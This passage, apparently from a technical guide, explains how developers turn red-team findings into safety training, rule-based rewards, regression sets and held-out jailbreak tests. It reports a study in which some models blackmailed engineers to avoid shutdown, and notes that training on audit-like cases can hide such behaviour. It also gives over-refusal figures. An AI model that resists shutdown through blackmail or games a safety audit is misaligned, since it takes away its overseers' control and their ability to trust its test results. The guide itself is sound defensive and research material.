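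The team can also search stored conversations for an attack testers have just discovered. The results show whether real users already know it, which helps with triage, and may include variants the testers missed. Peng and colleagues' approach depends on such a search. They assume that a developer can recognise a successful attack afterwards, even when a careful check would be too slow to run before the user receives the answer.

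### Changing the model through rewards

Developers can use red-team findings in safety training by collecting the prompts that succeeded and training the model to refuse them. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that this training didn't reliably carry over to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code, which was one reason they turned to classifiers.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method from OpenAI that turns written rules into a training signal. The rules don't search for strings. A language model estimates the probability that a statement about an answer is true, such as that it contains a short apology or judges the user. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a total reward of

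R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where H is a score for helpfulness, φ₁ is the probability that the first statement is true, and w₁ is the weight of that statement.

To find the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For each pair consisting of a better answer a and a worse answer b, the penalty is

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

The penalty is 0 when the better answer scores at least 1 point more than the worse one. Suppose a harmful answer scores 3 for helpfulness and a polite refusal scores 1. The penalty is 1 + 3 − 1, or 3. If the statement "the answer complies with the request" gets a weight of −4 for requests the model should refuse, the harmful answer's reward falls to −1 and the penalty becomes 0. The real system used around 20 such quantities for each kind of response.

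The researchers compared this method with training on people's ratings. Human judges who didn't know which model had written each answer found:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| People's safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards had the best F1 score, calculated here from the two columns, but F1 weights harmful answers and needless refusals equally. On unsafe prompts from WildChat, the researchers' own automated grader flagged forbidden content in about 4 per cent of answers from the model with rule-based rewards and 0.2 per cent of answers from the model trained on people's ratings. Rule-based rewards look like the better choice for rude language but the worse one for weapons instructions.

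The written rules make some findings easier to act on. After a first round of training on people's ratings, the model refused every harmless request in the test set, because the ratings included too few examples of bad refusals. In another experiment, some raters preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is little use to someone in another country. Fixing such faults often means collecting new ratings. With rule-based rewards, a developer can add a statement and recalculate the reward's weights on a laptop in a few minutes, though retraining the model takes much longer. The method also needs a capable grader. On statements that people had labelled, the largest grader's average accuracy was 94 per cent and the smallest's was 44 per cent.

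Researchers have since also tried to teach models the principles behind their training examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss its developer's written specification before training it on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on identical examples can learn different values from them if the earlier documents discussed different specifications.

### Training the model to pass the audit

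*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on test-like cases can give a false impression of safety. When an Anthropic test put models in fictional ethical dilemmas, some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in them.

Training on about 10,000 examples of dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on it only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 per cent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 per cent. But training on test-like dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the test had become less useful for detecting bad behaviour.

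A different set of examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, did better. Training on these produced the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a separate assessment. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate on the test was 19 per cent.

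The study concerns a model's own conduct rather than its answers to harmful requests, so the effects may differ in size in an audit of outputs. Kutasov and colleagues also think training directly on a problem is sensible if the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak. It becomes risky when the audit cases represent a much broader weakness. A rule filter carries the same risk if the team tests it only on the harmful answers its rules were based on.

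### Regression sets and held-out attacks

A regression set for the filter should contain the harmful answers themselves and needs only one run, while a set for the whole service should contain the prompts, which testers have to run repeatedly. If a prompt used to produce a harmful answer 20 per cent of the time, 14 failed attempts in a row are good evidence that the rate has fallen, but three are not.

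Each harmful item should have a harmless partner that differs only in what makes the first one harmful. Xiao and colleagues tested their household agent on such pairs, for example putting a fork in a microwave and putting a potato in it. A test of an output filter could pair an answer containing a real card number with the same answer containing an order number instead. The filter passes only if it blocks the first and delivers the second.

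Held-out attacks test whether a repair works on failures other than those used to make it. As before, variants of one attack have to stay on the same side of the split. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attacks whose techniques were missing from the training data, and Dai and Wang held out whole tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used attacks from people whose work had never gone into training, which prevents one tester's habits from appearing on both sides.

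A held-out test set can still influence the system if engineers use its results to make design choices. *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines two classifiers using the weights that gave the best result on the test attacks. Equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably made little difference, but a team that tunes dozens of rules this way will overestimate how well its filter works. Once engineers have studied a held-out failure to repair it, they should move it to the regression set and ask testers for new attacks.

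Retesting should involve both the person who found the failure, who knows how to vary it, and people who have never seen it. For an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers, testers in the paid programme found no jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to every target question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort. Each of these results then starts another cycle, as in Microsoft's repeated rounds of testing and repair.

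### Retiring a rule

Dai and Wang's test for merging instructions is also a good test of whether a classifier can replace a rule. They let a general instruction replace a specific one only if the general one covers the same cases, keeps the exceptions and doesn't restrict legitimate work any further. A classifier that catches everything the old rule caught but blocks twice as many harmless answers fails the last condition.

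The team should run the regression set with the rule switched off and also compare the rule with the classifier on real traffic. If the rule matches 45 harmful answers in a month and the classifier catches all of them, the classifier could still be missing up to about 6 per cent of such answers. That rate is acceptable for insults but probably not for leaked passwords.

When the team retires a rule, it should keep the rule's examples in the regression set. The next version of the classifier may miss outputs that the current one catches, and testing it on the old examples will show whether the rule needs to be restored.
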